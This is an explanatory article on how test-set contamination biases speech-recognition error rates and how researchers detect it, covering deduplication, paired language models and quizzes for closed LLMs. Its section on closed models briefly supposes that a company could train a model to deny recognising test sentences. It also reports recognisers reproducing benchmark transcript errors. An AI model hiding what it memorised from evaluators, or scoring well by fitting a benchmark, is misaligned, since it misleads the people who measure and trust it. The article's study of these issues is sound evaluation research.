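Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They compared their training transcripts with those of the test sets they thought most likely to overlap, and removed duplicates from the training data. Whisper learned from recordings paired with transcripts, so removing a transcript also removed its audio. The researchers name only one of these test sets, TED-LIUM 3, a collection of TED talks. They describe the filtering in one sentence and don't give the matching rule or the number of transcripts removed.

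This method suits TED talks because each has its own transcript. Removing a test talk's transcript leaves the speaker's ordinary phrases in the rest of the training data. But removing TED transcripts doesn't prevent overlap with the other test sets on which Radford and colleagues evaluated Whisper.

*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) describes the same step in more detail for an open counterpart to Whisper. The team listed every ten-token run in TED-LIUM 3 and removed any training transcript that contained one of them. This removed 286 of 17 million transcripts, or about 0.002%, so the effect on the models' general knowledge of English must have been negligible. Removing near-duplicates within the training data took out 505,000 transcripts. The team evaluated the models on 21 test sets but reports this check for only one. Matching on ten tokens would also miss shorter replies in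 the telephone conversations among the other sets.

The most thorough recent example is *ufakzeka-kulak* (Teke, 2026), a small Turkish speech recogniser. Teke put the transcripts of every development and test set into one exclusion list, then checked every training transcript and the text used to choose the model's word pieces against it for exact matches and shared runs of words. He also compared audio fingerprints, which identify the same recording even when its transcript differs. Of the 432 training utterances he removed, 206 were clips from one Turkish speech collection that matched by audio.

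Teke removed these 432 from a pool of about a million. The bias depends less on that proportion than on how many test sentences lost copies and how much those copies would have helped. His development and test sets contain more than 30,000 utterances, so the 432 removals probably affected only a small part of them. He had already removed every Common Voice training clip whose sentence or speaker was in the development or test set, but he does not report how many.

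Checking for duplicate audio is more important when speech collections are combined. *Nufo* (2026), a benchmark for Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, pools collections that different groups had released separately. Comparing the audio files showed that 699 recordings were in both the training and test data. The team also standardised the transcripts and checked for identical ones. Removing copied recordings does not make the estimated error rate too high, because a new speaker's recording will never be identical to one in the training data, but removing every matching transcript can, because new speakers do repeat common sentences.

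Deletion also covers only the text that the developers control. Whisper produced the transcripts for about 87% of the hours in Teke's training data, and a second recogniser checked them. Teke points out that the makers of both recognisers do not fully disclose their training data. If Whisper was trained on some of the test sentences, removing matching utterances from the Turkish pool would not undo the effect of that training on the remaining transcripts. Any effect on the new model's error rate would be indirect and is probably small.

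## How can two language models bracket the true error rate?

Leaving the test sentences in the language model's training text tends to make the measured WER too low, and deleting them tends to make it too high. Developers can therefore train two language models, a favourable one on text that contains the test sentences and an unfavourable one on the same text without them. If certain assumptions hold, the recogniser's WER on new speech lies between the two measured WERs.

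### Building the pair

The two models should differ only in whether their training text contains the test sentences. Otherwise a difference in WER could have some other cause.

1. Developers search the training text for the test sentences and their near copies, and make a second version of the text without them.
2. They add other text of the same kind to the second version until it is as long as the original.
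3. They train one model on each version with the same settings. For n-gram models that means the same n and the same smoothing, and for neural networks the same size and number of training steps.
4. They tune the language-model weight a and the length term b for each model with the same search, on recordings that share no source with the training text.
5. They run the same recogniser on the same test recordings with each model, and report both WERs.

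Both models also need the same vocabulary, preferably from a separately compiled word list. If the list came from the original text, the unfavourable model could still output names that occur only in the test sentences, which would lower its WER.

In the earlier 10.2% example, shared sentences made up 30% of the test, and a language model trained independently of the test gave a WER of 6% on them and 12% on the others. Suppose the unfavourable model gives 7% on the shared sentences, because the deletion also removed copies that an independent collection would have contained by chance.

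| Language model | WER, shared sentences | WER, other sentences | WER, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 2% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Trained independently of the test | 6% | 12% | 10.2% |
| Unfavourable | 7% | 12% | 10.5% |

The range from 9.0% to 10.5% contains the true error rate. Scoring only the unshared sentences gives 12%, well above that range. The two models give a better estimate here because both are scored on the full test, with its original mix of easy and hard sentences.

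### Why the right answer should lie in between

The bracket depends on how many copies of a test sentence each model trains on. The unfavourable model trains on none. A model trained on an independent collection trains on the copies that occur there by chance, and the favourable model trains on about as many, plus any from a source that its training text shares with the test. On average, the independent model therefore trains on at least as many copies as the unfavourable model and at most as many as the favourable one.

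If more copies mean fewer errors, the WERs follow the opposite order:

WER with the favourable model ≤ WER on new speech ≤ WER with the unfavourable model

The true error rate need not lie midway between the two estimates. The unfavourable model's estimate is nearly right for long encyclopedia sentences, which an independent text collection would rarely contain. The favourable model's estimate is nearly right for everyday stock phrases, which such a collection would contain many times. Developers who know where their test sentences came from can often tell which estimate is closer to the true rate.

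### Reading the gap

If the gap between the two WERs is narrow, how the developers treated the overlap probably matters little, and either figure should do. If the gap is wide, the reported WER depends largely on the choice of training text, and quoting only one figure is misleading even if the developers describe their filtering carefully.

The gap on the full test equals the fraction of its words that are in shared sentences, multiplied by the difference between the two models' WERs on those sentences. In the example, that is 0.3 × (7 − 2) = 1.5 points. The gap can therefore be small because few sentences are shared or because the recogniser hardly relies on its language model.

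The range also helps developers compare recognisers. If one recogniser ranges from 8.0% to 9.0% and another from 9.5% to 10.5%, the first is better wherever the true error rates fall within those ranges. If the ranges overlap, developers can still compare the two lower ends and the two upper ends. A recogniser with lower error rates at both ends is probably better, though by an uncertain margin.

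### How the range can miss the right answer

#### Higher scores that remove no errors

The argument assumes that extra copies reduce errors. That can fail when the test contains near-duplicates, such as the earlier sentences about the train on Tuesday and on Thursday. The favourable model trains on both sentences, so neither becomes much more probable relative to the other.

Random variation in training is a bigger problem for neural networks. Training a 5-gram model twice on the same text gives the same model, so if the favourable model does worse, the text must be the reason. Training a neural network twice usually gives two somewhat different networks, because the starting values and the order of the text are random. Their WERs would differ even if neither had trained on any test sentences, and this difference can hide a small effect of shared sentences or reverse its apparent sign.

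#### Near copies that survive the deletion

If the developers delete only exact copies, the unfavourable model may still train on slightly different versions of the test sentences. In the example, suppose these near copies let it reach 3% on the shared sentences instead of 7%. Its WER on the full test is then 9.3%, which gives a narrow range of 9.0% to 9.3% that misses the right answer of 10.2% by almost a percentage point. How far a narrow range can be trusted depends on how thorough the search for copies was, so developers should publish the matching rule along with the two WERs.

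Both ends of the range could also be too low if another part of the recogniser has trained on the test sentences. For example, the Basque LLM that de Zuazo and colleagues used was built on Llama 2. If someone trained two versions of it, one with the test sentences in the Basque text and one without, both would keep whatever Llama 2 had already learned from those sentences.

#### Weights that suit only one model

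Tuning on shared sentences gives the favourable model too much weight, which adds errors on unshared sentences and can push its WER above the true error rate.

An unfavourable language model with too high a weight can do worse than no language model at all, but this upper end of the range is easier to correct than the lower end. De Zuazo and colleagues let their search choose any weight from 0 to 5 for the n-gram model, so it could switch the model off by choosing 0. A sensible developer would switch off a language model that added errors, so where the recogniser can work alone, its WER without a language model is a second upper limit. Developers should report it with the other two figures.

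### A forerunner: recognising speech without sound

*Updating the Silent Speech Challenge Benchmark with Deep Learning* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports two WERs for the same recogniser, one from a language model well matched to the test and one from a more general model. The recogniser identifies silently mouthed words from ultrasound images of the tongue and video of the lips. The data came from one person, who mouthed 2,342 training sentences. The test was 100 short sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, 1,023 words in total.

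The existing benchmark came with a language model that predicts each word from the previous one, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text with a fixed vocabulary of 5,000 words. A closed vocabulary, certain to cover the test, tends to make the WER too low, while a vocabulary taken only from a small training set may lack words in the test and make the WER too high. Because of these two concerns, Ji and colleagues repeated the test with a less specialised model of the same type, whose training text also included other newswire and some dictation by journalists.

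| Image features | Recogniser | WER, *Wall Street Journal* model | WER, broader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | simplest | 40.47% | 45.55% |
| Original | intermediate | 12.71% | 17.40% |
| Original | neural network | 6.45% | 11.44% |
| New | simplest | 59.92% | 58.55% |
| New | intermediate | 14.76% | 21.70% |
| New | neural network | 7.72% | 13.98% |

With the original image features, the broader model added about 5 points to the word error rate whether the recogniser was poor or good. For the neural network, this was a large relative increase, from 66 errors (6.45%) to 117 (11.44%). If errors were independent, the 95% intervals would be about ±1.5 and ±2 points, respectively. Errors cluster within sentences, so the real intervals are wider, but the gap is probably not just chance.

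The paper's main result holds with either language model, because the neural network beat the earlier benchmark result of 17.4% with both.

These two models don't fully qualify as a favourable and an unfavourable model, though, because nobody deleted the test sentences from either training text, and the broader text also contained *Wall Street Journal* articles. The two WERs show how much the result depends on the choice of language model, but 11.44% is not an upper limit. Someone using such a device to answer a phone call in a meeting, a use Ji and colleagues mention, will say things unlike either training text. The simplest recogniser also did slightly better with the broader model on the new features, so even the expected order of the two models was not guaranteed.

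### Maltese: 16.65% or 54.67%

In *Analysis of Data Augmentation Methods for Low-Resource Maltese ASR*, DeMarco, Mena and colleagues (2021) trained both language models, which they call "LM in Favor" and "LM Against". They were studying how to train a recogniser with very little Maltese speech, and wanted to explain why they had left language models out of their main experiments.

DeMarco and colleagues had only one Maltese speech collection for testing, and its sentences came from Korpus Malti, a collection of parliamentary debates, news, law, literature and other writing. Korpus Malti was also the largest text available for training a language model. Leaving the test sentences in the training text would favour the recogniser, and the researchers expected that filtering them out would put it at a disadvantage. They trained one 6-gram model with the test sentences and one without, and tested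 both on 250 utterances, about 19 minutes of speech. The baseline recogniser was trained on about six hours of Maltese recordings, and the best one was also trained on 99 hours of synthetic Maltese speech and 100 hours of English.

| Language model | WER, baseline recogniser | WER, best recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.71% | 48.97% |
| "LM Against" (test sentences removed) | 59.04% | 54.67% |
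| "LM in Favor" (test sentences included) | 20.87% | 16.65% |

The gap is 38 points for both recognisers, under conditions that were nearly ideal for a wide one. The whole test came from the same source as the language model's text, and there was probably little of that text. *MASRI-HEADSET*, whose settings the team followed, describes a selection of just over 28,000 sentences plus 3,614 training transcripts. The best recogniser also got about half the words wrong without a language model, so a language model trained on the test sentences had many errors to correct.

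The true error rate is probably much closer to the upper end of the range. DeMarco and colleagues describe the filtered model as biased against the test, but sentences from parliamentary debates and law reports rarely recur word for word, so the bias from deleting matching sentences alone should be small.

The size of the model file suggests that the filter removed more than it should have. The file shrank by 8%, from about 9.5 to 8.7 megabytes, while 250 sentences would be less than 1% of a text of that size. If the filter also removed other sentences, "LM Against" was weaker than a model trained on independent text.

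Compared with using no language model, "LM Against" lowered the baseline recogniser's word error rate by 4.7 points but raised the best recogniser's by 5.7 points. A language-model weight that was too high for the better recogniser would explain the increase, as would words missing from a small vocabulary. The language model in *MASRI-HEADSET* lacked 87 words from its test. *Vakyansh* (2022), which describes a speech toolkit for Indian languages, reports that a language model can also raise the error rate when its text is completely different from the test text, but that is unlikely here because both Maltese texts came from Korpus Malti. Whatever the cause, the developers could have switched the language model off, so the best recogniser's 48.97% without it is a better upper limit than its 54.67% with it.

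Even the corrected range, 16.65% to 48.97%, is too wide to show how good the recogniser is with a language model. The results do support the comparison between the two recognisers, because the better one had a lower error rate in all three rows, by 14.7 points without a language model and by a little over 4 points with either language model.

The range also applies only to these recognisers. An earlier Maltese system in *MASRI-HEADSET*, built with the Kaldi toolkit, reached a WER of 10.56%, lower than the favourable figure for the best recogniser here. It was tested on 250 utterances from an earlier version of the same collection, and its language model was trained on text that excluded them.

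### LLMs trained with and without 82 books

The two n-gram models in the Maltese experiment gave a very large gap. The best evidence on LLMs comes from Tseng and colleagues, who trained them from scratch with and without the books that some LibriSpeech test sentences come from.

The team needed sentences that were absent from their ordinary training text, so that adding them would make a difference. Because the ordinary text was a sample of the Pile, they took the 82 evaluation books that the Pile lacks and mixed them at random into the training text for some of the LLMs. About 4,250 of the 11,126 evaluation utterances come from these books.

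The paper uses "leaked" in two ways. In its survey of the Pile, leaked sentences are those from the 128 books in the Pile. In its training experiments, they are those from the 82 books that the team added, and the sentences from the 128 books are called "non-leaked". The labels are swapped, so a reader who applies the first definition to the results tables will read them backwards. Here, "added sentences" are those from the 82 books and "other sentences" are those from the 128.

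The LLMs followed the design of Pythia and had 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 15 to 60 billion tokens, roughly 5% to 20% of the Pile. Both LLMs in each pair trained for the same number of steps, so the books replaced a small amount of other text.

#### A small gain for each word

In the pair for which the paper gives both figures, perplexity on the added sentences was 126.34 for the LLM trained without the books and 123.84 for the one trained with them. The average gain is

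ln(126.34 / 123.84) ≈ 0.02 nats per word

which makes each word about 2% more probable on average.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an LLM with 1.4 billion parameters on text that contained each book twice, as Llama 1's training text did on average. Its perplexity was 4.742 lower on the added sentences and 0.809 lower on the others than that of the LLM trained without the books. A drop of 4.742 from about 126 raises the average log probability by nearly 0.04 nats per word.

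The books might help just because they add more old-fashioned fiction and non-fiction, which resembles all of LibriSpeech. To check this, the team trained an LLM of the same size on 82 random books from LibriSpeech's training set, which contain no evaluation sentences. Perplexity fell by only 0.583 on the sentences from the original 82 books and by 0.288 on the others. Most of the gain therefore comes from training on the test sentences themselves.

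The effect was largest for the largest LLM. It also stayed about the same when the team increased the total amount of training text, even though the few hundred thousand words of test material then made up a smaller share of it. Both results suggest some caution about applying the small figures to larger LLMs, which may memorise more.

Still, 0.02 nats per word is tiny beside the 7.8 nats that one copy can add to a single word's score in a 5-gram model. Over a 20-word sentence, the LLM's average gain adds up to 0.4 nats. In a recogniser that gives the LLM's score a weight of 2, that adds 0.8 points, which can correct an error only if the wrong transcript led by less than that. At the same weight, one new word in the 5-gram model can add more than 15 points. The LLM's gains could be much larger than average on a few names, but if so, they should show up in the recogniser's errors.

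#### What happened to the error rates

Tseng and colleagues then built recognisers around the LLMs. They kept the speech encoder and the LLM fixed and trained only the projector between them, on 960 hours of LibriSpeech training recordings. Any difference between the LLMs therefore carried over into the recognisers. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and averaged the results.

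The table gives the WER for the recognisers that used the 6.9-billion-parameter LLMs and wrote lower-case transcripts without punctuation. In each pair, the first WER is for the LLM trained without the 82 books. The last column is the change on the added sentences minus the change on the other sentences. It should be negative if training on a sentence helps the recogniser to transcribe it.

| Evaluation set | WER, added sentences | Change | WER, other sentences | Change | Difference between the changes |
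|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-clean | 3.59% → 3.77% | +0.18 | 3.28% → 2.77% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| dev-other | 6.51% → 5.93% | −0.58 | 7.39% → 7.01% | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| test-clean | 3.94% → 3.50% | −0.44 | 3.96% → 3.61% | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| test-other | 6.85% → 6.97% | +0.12 | 6.88% → 6.89% | +0.01 | +0.11 |

The last column is positive for two sets and negative for two. Its average of +0.13 points is slightly in the wrong direction and much smaller than the spread between the sets. On dev-clean and test-other, the LLM trained on the added sentences did worse on those sentences, so the bounds are reversed. If training on the books affects WER here, this experiment is too noisy to show it.

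Adding the 82 books should have little effect on sentences from other books, but WER on those sentences fell by 0.35 to 0.51 points on three of the four sets. Noise from chance differences between the two LLMs is a likely cause. The extra literary text might also have helped a little, although adding such text had a very small effect on perplexity in the test with 82 random books.

Pooling the two groups of sentences would give a misleading result. About 62% of the sentences in each set are not in the added books, and weighting the dev-clean figures accordingly gives a WER of about 3.4% for the model trained without the books and 3.15% for the model trained with them. That looks like a normal range, with the second model ahead by a quarter of a point, but the whole improvement comes from sentences that were not in the added books. Developers who report a pair of WERs should therefore give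 both separately for the shared and the unshared sentences.

The team also trained recognisers to write normal punctuation and capitals, as the books do, which should make memorised sentences more likely to show up. For these recognisers they report character error rates instead of word error rates. The same subtraction gives +0.04, +0.17, −0.29 and −0.16 points, so the sign is again mixed. They checked the errors by hand and saw no obvious difference in the kinds of mistakes.

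Perplexity showed a clearer effect for the punctuated recognisers. With the audio as input, the 6.9-billion-parameter LLM trained on the books had a lower perplexity on the added sentences in all four sets, and a higher one on the other sentences in all four. On dev-other, for example, perplexity on the added sentences fell from 1.858 to 1.834. But the gain was only 0.003 to 0.013 nats per word, less than the 0.02 nats from text alone, because the audio already determined most of the words. Perplexity is therefore a more sensitive test than WER of whether an LLM has trained on a sentence, though WER is still the figure users care about.

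This pair mainly measures the optimistic bias. The LLM without the books is close to an LLM trained independently of the 82 books. It is not an unfavourable, handicapped model, because its training text was not stripped of every sentence, such as "see you then", that also appears in a test book. A pair in which one LLM's training text had been filtered that thoroughly might show a larger gap, but no speech experiment with LLMs has measured that gap on this scale.

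### How many repeats a small gap needs

The amount of test speech and the randomness of training both limit how small a gap a pair of models can measure, and the two limits need different remedies.

Developers can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test speech. A program draws utterances at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the original size. It calculates both WERs on that set, records the difference, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences form the confidence interval. Both models are scored on the same utterances because a difficult recording raises both WERs, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. If each speaker reads many sentences, drawing whole speakers is better than drawing individual utterances.

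Tseng and colleagues used a bootstrap with 1,000 samples for their perplexities, but their table of error rates gives only the averages. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) reports an interval for a difference. Adding Common Voice recordings to its own training data, after removing any sentence in its development or test set, lowered the character error rate by 4.1 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.9. A similar interval around the gap between a favourable and an unfavourable model would show whether the gap differs from zero. De Zuazo and colleagues instead applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the WERs of individual sentences. It ranks the sentences by how much their WER changed and checks whether the improvements outweigh the deteriorations. This shows whether a change is likely to be real, but not how large it is in points.

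A bootstrap of the test set treats the trained models as fixed, so it cannot measure how much a second training run would change the result. That takes repeated training. If WER varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and developers train each member of the pair n times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ × √(2/n)

If, for illustration, the standard deviation across runs were 0.3 points, five runs of each model would give a standard error of 0.19 points for the gap between them. The runs could then reliably detect a gap of half a point but not one of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take 72 runs of each model.

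Repeated runs also need to vary every random step. The five seeds in the experiment by Tseng and colleagues appear to vary the training of the recogniser but not of the LLM. If one LLM happened to come out slightly better than its twin, all five recognisers built on it would share the advantage, and averaging their results would not remove it. Comparing against the unshared sentences, as in the last column of the table, removes the part of the advantage that affects all sentences equally.

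This correction assumes that training on the shared sentences does not affect results on the others, which is not always true. *Hubble* (2025), a set of LLMs trained in pairs with and without inserted test material, includes a test whose sentences differ only slightly from one another. The LLMs trained with insertions got more than half of the examples that were never inserted right, and the similarity between the examples made it hard to isolate the effect of inserting any one of them. In speech, the unshared sentences should come from different books or articles than the shared ones, as they did in the LibriSpeech experiment.

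Inserting the sentences many times can also produce a measurable effect. On a text test where the *Hubble* models already scored above 96% without insertions, the insertions raised accuracy on examples that occurred more than 16 times. A good recogniser is in a similar position, since it already gets most words right. If dozens of copies of a test sentence leave WER unchanged, one copy is unlikely to matter, but a drop in WER would be little evidence of the effect of a single copy.

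Repeats take little computation for n-gram models, which ordinary computers can train on millions of sentences, but a great deal for LLMs. Tseng and colleagues needed 15 days on eight graphics processors to train one LLM of 6.9 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, and four days for one of 1.4 billion. Training five pairs at the larger size would take 150 days on the same machine, with each LLM trained on only a tenth of the Pile. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) identifies the computation needed for retraining as the drawback of measuring contamination this way, and examines the overlap after training instead.

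## What can be tested when the training text is secret?

Counting shared sentences, filtering them out and training a pair of language models all require the training text, which Zhang and colleagues found most LLM developers keep secret. Researchers can still test a model on newly written sentences, question it about published ones, and check its transcripts for words the audio does not support. These tests give evidence about what the model trained on, but none measures the bias as directly as a pair of models would.

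### Sentences the model cannot have read

If an LLM corrects a recogniser's transcripts partly from memory, it should correct fewer errors in sentences that were never online. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* on West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. Overlap is a particular concern in small languages because little text exists, and test makers and LLM developers tend to take it from the same few sources.

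Their recogniser was XLS-R, a network pretrained on speech in 128 languages, which they trained further on 5.5 hours of Frisian recordings from Common Voice. It produced its five best transcripts for each test recording. GPT-5.1, an LLM from OpenAI, then wrote a new transcript based on those five, so a memorised sentence could help it more than if it had only reordered them.

The Common Voice sentences, many of them from Wikipedia, were public. For comparison, the team collected 203 Frisian sentences that should be new to any LLM. A native speaker wrote 100 of them for the study, and the other 103 came from a storybook with no electronic version online. Four native speakers, all men, read the sentences in a sound-insulated laboratory, producing 811 recordings with a total length of 1.5 hours.

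| | WER, Common Voice | WER, new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Recogniser with a three-word language model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Always choosing the best of the five candidates | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| Correction by GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 cut WER by 34% on Common Voice and 35% on the new sentences. On the new sentences, its WER was also much lower than always choosing the best of the five candidates would have given. It must therefore have supplied many words that the recogniser had missed, even though these sentences were almost certainly not in its training text.

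The three-word language model is a useful control because the team trained it only on the Common Voice training transcripts. It cut WER by 10% on Common Voice and 9% on the new sentences, so the two sets seem about equally easy to improve for a model trained on neither test set. GPT-5.1's corrections were also similar on both sets. It fixed 45% of the errors on Common Voice and 43% on the new sentences, and introduced one new error for every four or five it fixed.

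This is good evidence against a large optimistic bias, but it could miss a small one, because the two sets differ in more than whether their text was public. The new sentences were much harder for the recogniser, which had trained on Common Voice recordings. They were also longer, which gives an LLM more context. The error counts and WERs imply about 15 words per recording, compared with nine on Common Voice. If, for example, GPT-5.1 would have removed only 28% of the errors from Common Voice sentences it had never read, overlap would have lowered the Common Voice WER by about 0.8 points, and the length of the new sentences would have hidden this by making correction easier there.

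The sample is also smaller than 811 recordings suggests, because four readings of one sentence test the recogniser on four voices but test the LLM's knowledge of the text on only one sentence. The team tried GPT-5.1 with zero, one, three, five and ten worked examples in the prompt, and the WERs above are the best for each set, so both are slightly too low. Four men in a quiet room are a poor sample of Frisian speakers, so 21.1% is not a general estimate of the recogniser's WER, although this matters less for the comparison.

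New sentences can also end up in training text once researchers test a model on them. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late 2022 and October 2023. In 90 of them, researchers pasted test material into the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on what users typed. Together they submitted about 4.7 million examples from 263 data sets, sometimes with the correct answers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this material it trained on. Hao and colleagues used OpenAI's programming interface, whose terms excluded training on customers' data.

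### Asking the model whether it recognises the test

Researchers can also question the LLM about a published test set. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) does this with multiple-choice questions and needs no access to the model's training text or internal probabilities. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to correct transcripts, and adapted the quiz for speech to check whether the models had been trained on the reference transcripts.

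For each test sentence, GPT-4 wrote versions with some words replaced by synonyms. The team showed the model under test the original and one of these versions, picked at random. In their example, "surrounded by sounds of church bell in sunlight and birdsong" becomes "encircled by noises of chapel chime in sunshine and avian melodies". They named the test set in the prompt and asked the model which sentence came from it word for word. The model could also answer that neither did. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the sentences, because LLMs sometimes favour an option for its position.

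The experiment used 100 random sentences from each of five test sets. Two were controls with restricted access, so their text was less likely to be in the models' training data. The table shows how often each model picked the original sentence.

| Test set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (test-other) | 7% | 33% |
| TED-LIUM 3 | 5% | 22% |
| Artie Bias, a part of Common Voice | 14% | 15% |
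| MGB-3, broadcast recordings (control) | 4% | 2% |
| Linguaskill, unpublished assessments (control) | 3% | 9% |

A model that had never read the sentences should answer "neither" nearly every time, so the baseline is close to zero, not 50%. GPT-4's scores on LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM are far above its scores on the controls. With only 100 sentences per set, the difference between 15% and 9% could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that contamination is not a significant issue for GPT-3.5 but that GPT-4 shows some.

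GPT-4 could also have scored high by picking the sentence that sounds like an old book, without having seen that sentence in training. The altered sentences often sound odd, and "avian melodies" is an unlikely phrase in any collection of speech. GPT-4's training text also contained a great deal about LibriSpeech, presumably including the fact that it consists of old books. It probably contained less about Linguaskill, so "neither" would be the natural answer there. A better control would test GPT-4 with the same question on sentences from old novels that are not in LibriSpeech.

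The quiz can also miss the kind of overlap that matters most for language models. An LLM's training text includes the test sentences if it includes the Project Gutenberg novel they come from, but nothing in the novel connects them with LibriSpeech. The LLM may therefore have no basis for choosing the original sentence, which is still the correct answer.

#### Can a closed model hide what it has memorised?

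Balloccu and colleagues give two reasons to distrust this kind of test. Some closed models have filters that block text closely matching their training data, so a model may fail to reproduce a sentence it has memorised. The tests also detect only nearly complete memorisation, but ordinary training on test material can improve a model's results without making it able to reproduce any of that material.

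These objections concern tests that ask a model to complete or reproduce a test example. They apply less strongly to the quiz, because a filter that blocks long copied passages would not block a one-letter answer, and recognising a sentence is easier than reciting it. But a company could train a model to answer "neither" to such questions. Golchin and Surdeanu report that developers' updates already make LLMs more resistant to earlier detection methods. A high score on the quiz is therefore some evidence of contamination, but a low score is very weak evidence against it.

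Neither score gives the effect on WER. Ma and colleagues' correction results do not follow the quiz results:

| Test set | GPT-4 picked the original | Change in WER, first recogniser | Change in WER, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (test-other) | 33% | −16% | −9.5% |
| TED-LIUM 3 | 22% | −33% | +18% |
| Artie Bias | 15% | −27% | −17% |

Because the first recogniser was trained on LibriSpeech, it left GPT-4 fewer errors to correct on that test set, so GPT-4's smaller gain there is not surprising. The result for Whisper on TED-LIUM is more informative, because GPT-4 seemed to recognise some of the sentences, yet its corrections raised WER from 3.89% to 4.60%. Ma and colleagues trace this to Whisper's candidate transcripts, which often differed only in which words they left out. GPT-4 tended to choose the more coherent candidate and lose words. If it had memorised the talks well enough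 to repeat them, it should have put the missing words back.

Researchers sometimes infer contamination from high scores alone. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues (2026) suspect that Google's Gemini models trained on Speech-MASSIVE, a set of spoken commands. Gemini 3 Flash identified the purpose of 80% of the commands, compared with 68% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the set's category labels. The labels are better evidence than the scores, since a better model would also score higher. The researchers work at Google but write that they don't know whether Gemini trained on the recordings.

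### Transcripts that the audio does not support

Recognisers can be tested by examining the transcripts they produce. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for places in two popular tests where the audio alone could not lead to the official transcript. If a recogniser writes the official version there, it must be relying on something other than the audio. The team, which works at the voice AI company Hume AI, tested 11 recognisers that anyone can download.

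#### Wrong transcripts

VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, contains many transcription errors. To find them, the team ran four recognisers on the English test recordings and flagged each place where all four disagreed with the official transcript in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 recordings, affecting about 3% of the words. On a subset that people had corrected by hand, 93% of the flagged errors matched the human corrections. For each recogniser, the team then calculated how often it reproduced the official error instead of writing what the speaker said. (They scored each of the four flagging recognisers only on errors that the other three agreed on.)

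*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) describes a recording in which a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" but the official transcript omits "Thank you". Six of the 11 recognisers also left out those words. Only one left them out when the same sentence was spoken in a cloned voice of a different parliamentary speaker, recorded after all 11 had finished training. All 11 included the words when a stock synthetic voice said the sentence.

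The table shows how often each recogniser reproduced the official errors. The middle column is for the same recordings with eight seconds of ordinary conversation added at the end. The last column is for parliamentary recordings from June 2026, which the team collected in the same way as the original set and which contain the same kind of errors.

| Recogniser | VoxPopuli test | With conversation added | New recordings |
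|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite-Speech | 21% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs-Audio | 21% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The recognisers in the top six rows also had the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. All the others had a WER of 6.5% or more. On the VoxPopuli test, the top six reproduced 22% of the transcript errors on average and the other five 5%. On the new recordings, the averages were much closer, at 14.5% and 11%. Some agreement with wrong transcripts is therefore normal, perhaps because the audio is unclear or the four recognisers flagged a correct transcript by mistake.

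These errors in the reference transcripts can affect the ranking. If they affect 3% of the words, a recogniser that transcribes the audio perfectly has a WER of about 3%. Reproducing 30% of the errors would lower a recogniser's WER by roughly 0.9 points, and reproducing 2% would lower it by less than 0.1. The difference, about 0.8 points, is larger than the 0.7-point gap between the worst of the top six recognisers and the best of the others.

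#### Silenced numbers and spelling variants

The team also replaced spoken numbers with silence and checked whether the recognisers wrote them anyway. They chose numbers because the surrounding words rarely reveal them. On LibriSpeech, the strongest recognisers supplied up to 40% of the missing numbers. Cohere Transcribe supplied 18.5% on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new parliamentary recordings, but Canary-Qwen showed no such drop, with 5.1% and 6.2%. In a stricter comparison, a cloned voice of a new parliamentary speaker read the same sentences as the original recordings. The drop from the original recordings to the cloned voice was clear for only these two recognisers.

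The third test uses words with two spellings that sound the same. LibriSpeech transcripts contain both "any one" and "anyone", depending on the book. The team calculated how often a recogniser matched the transcript for each spelling and took the lower figure. A recogniser that always writes "anyone" scores 0%, because it never matches "any one", and one that picks at random scores at most about 50%. Eight of the 11 recognisers scored above 50%. Six also scored significantly above 50% on "Mr", which VoxPopuli uses, and "Mister", which LibriSpeech uses. Matching the spelling does not lower WER if the scorer standardises it first, but it shows that the recogniser can detect which kind of transcript the test set uses.

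#### Why this is not text overlap alone

A language model that had read the official text could leave out "Thank you", fill in a silenced year or choose "any one", but it would do so whatever voice spoke the sentence, because the words are the same. Most of the top six recognisers changed their transcripts when the voice changed or when the team added unrelated speech. Conversely, when the team added a piece of a VoxPopuli recording to sentences in new cloned voices, five recognisers reproduced 4 to 10 percentage points more of the official errors than when it added other speech. These recognisers had therefore learned to connect the sound of the benchmark with its transcripts.

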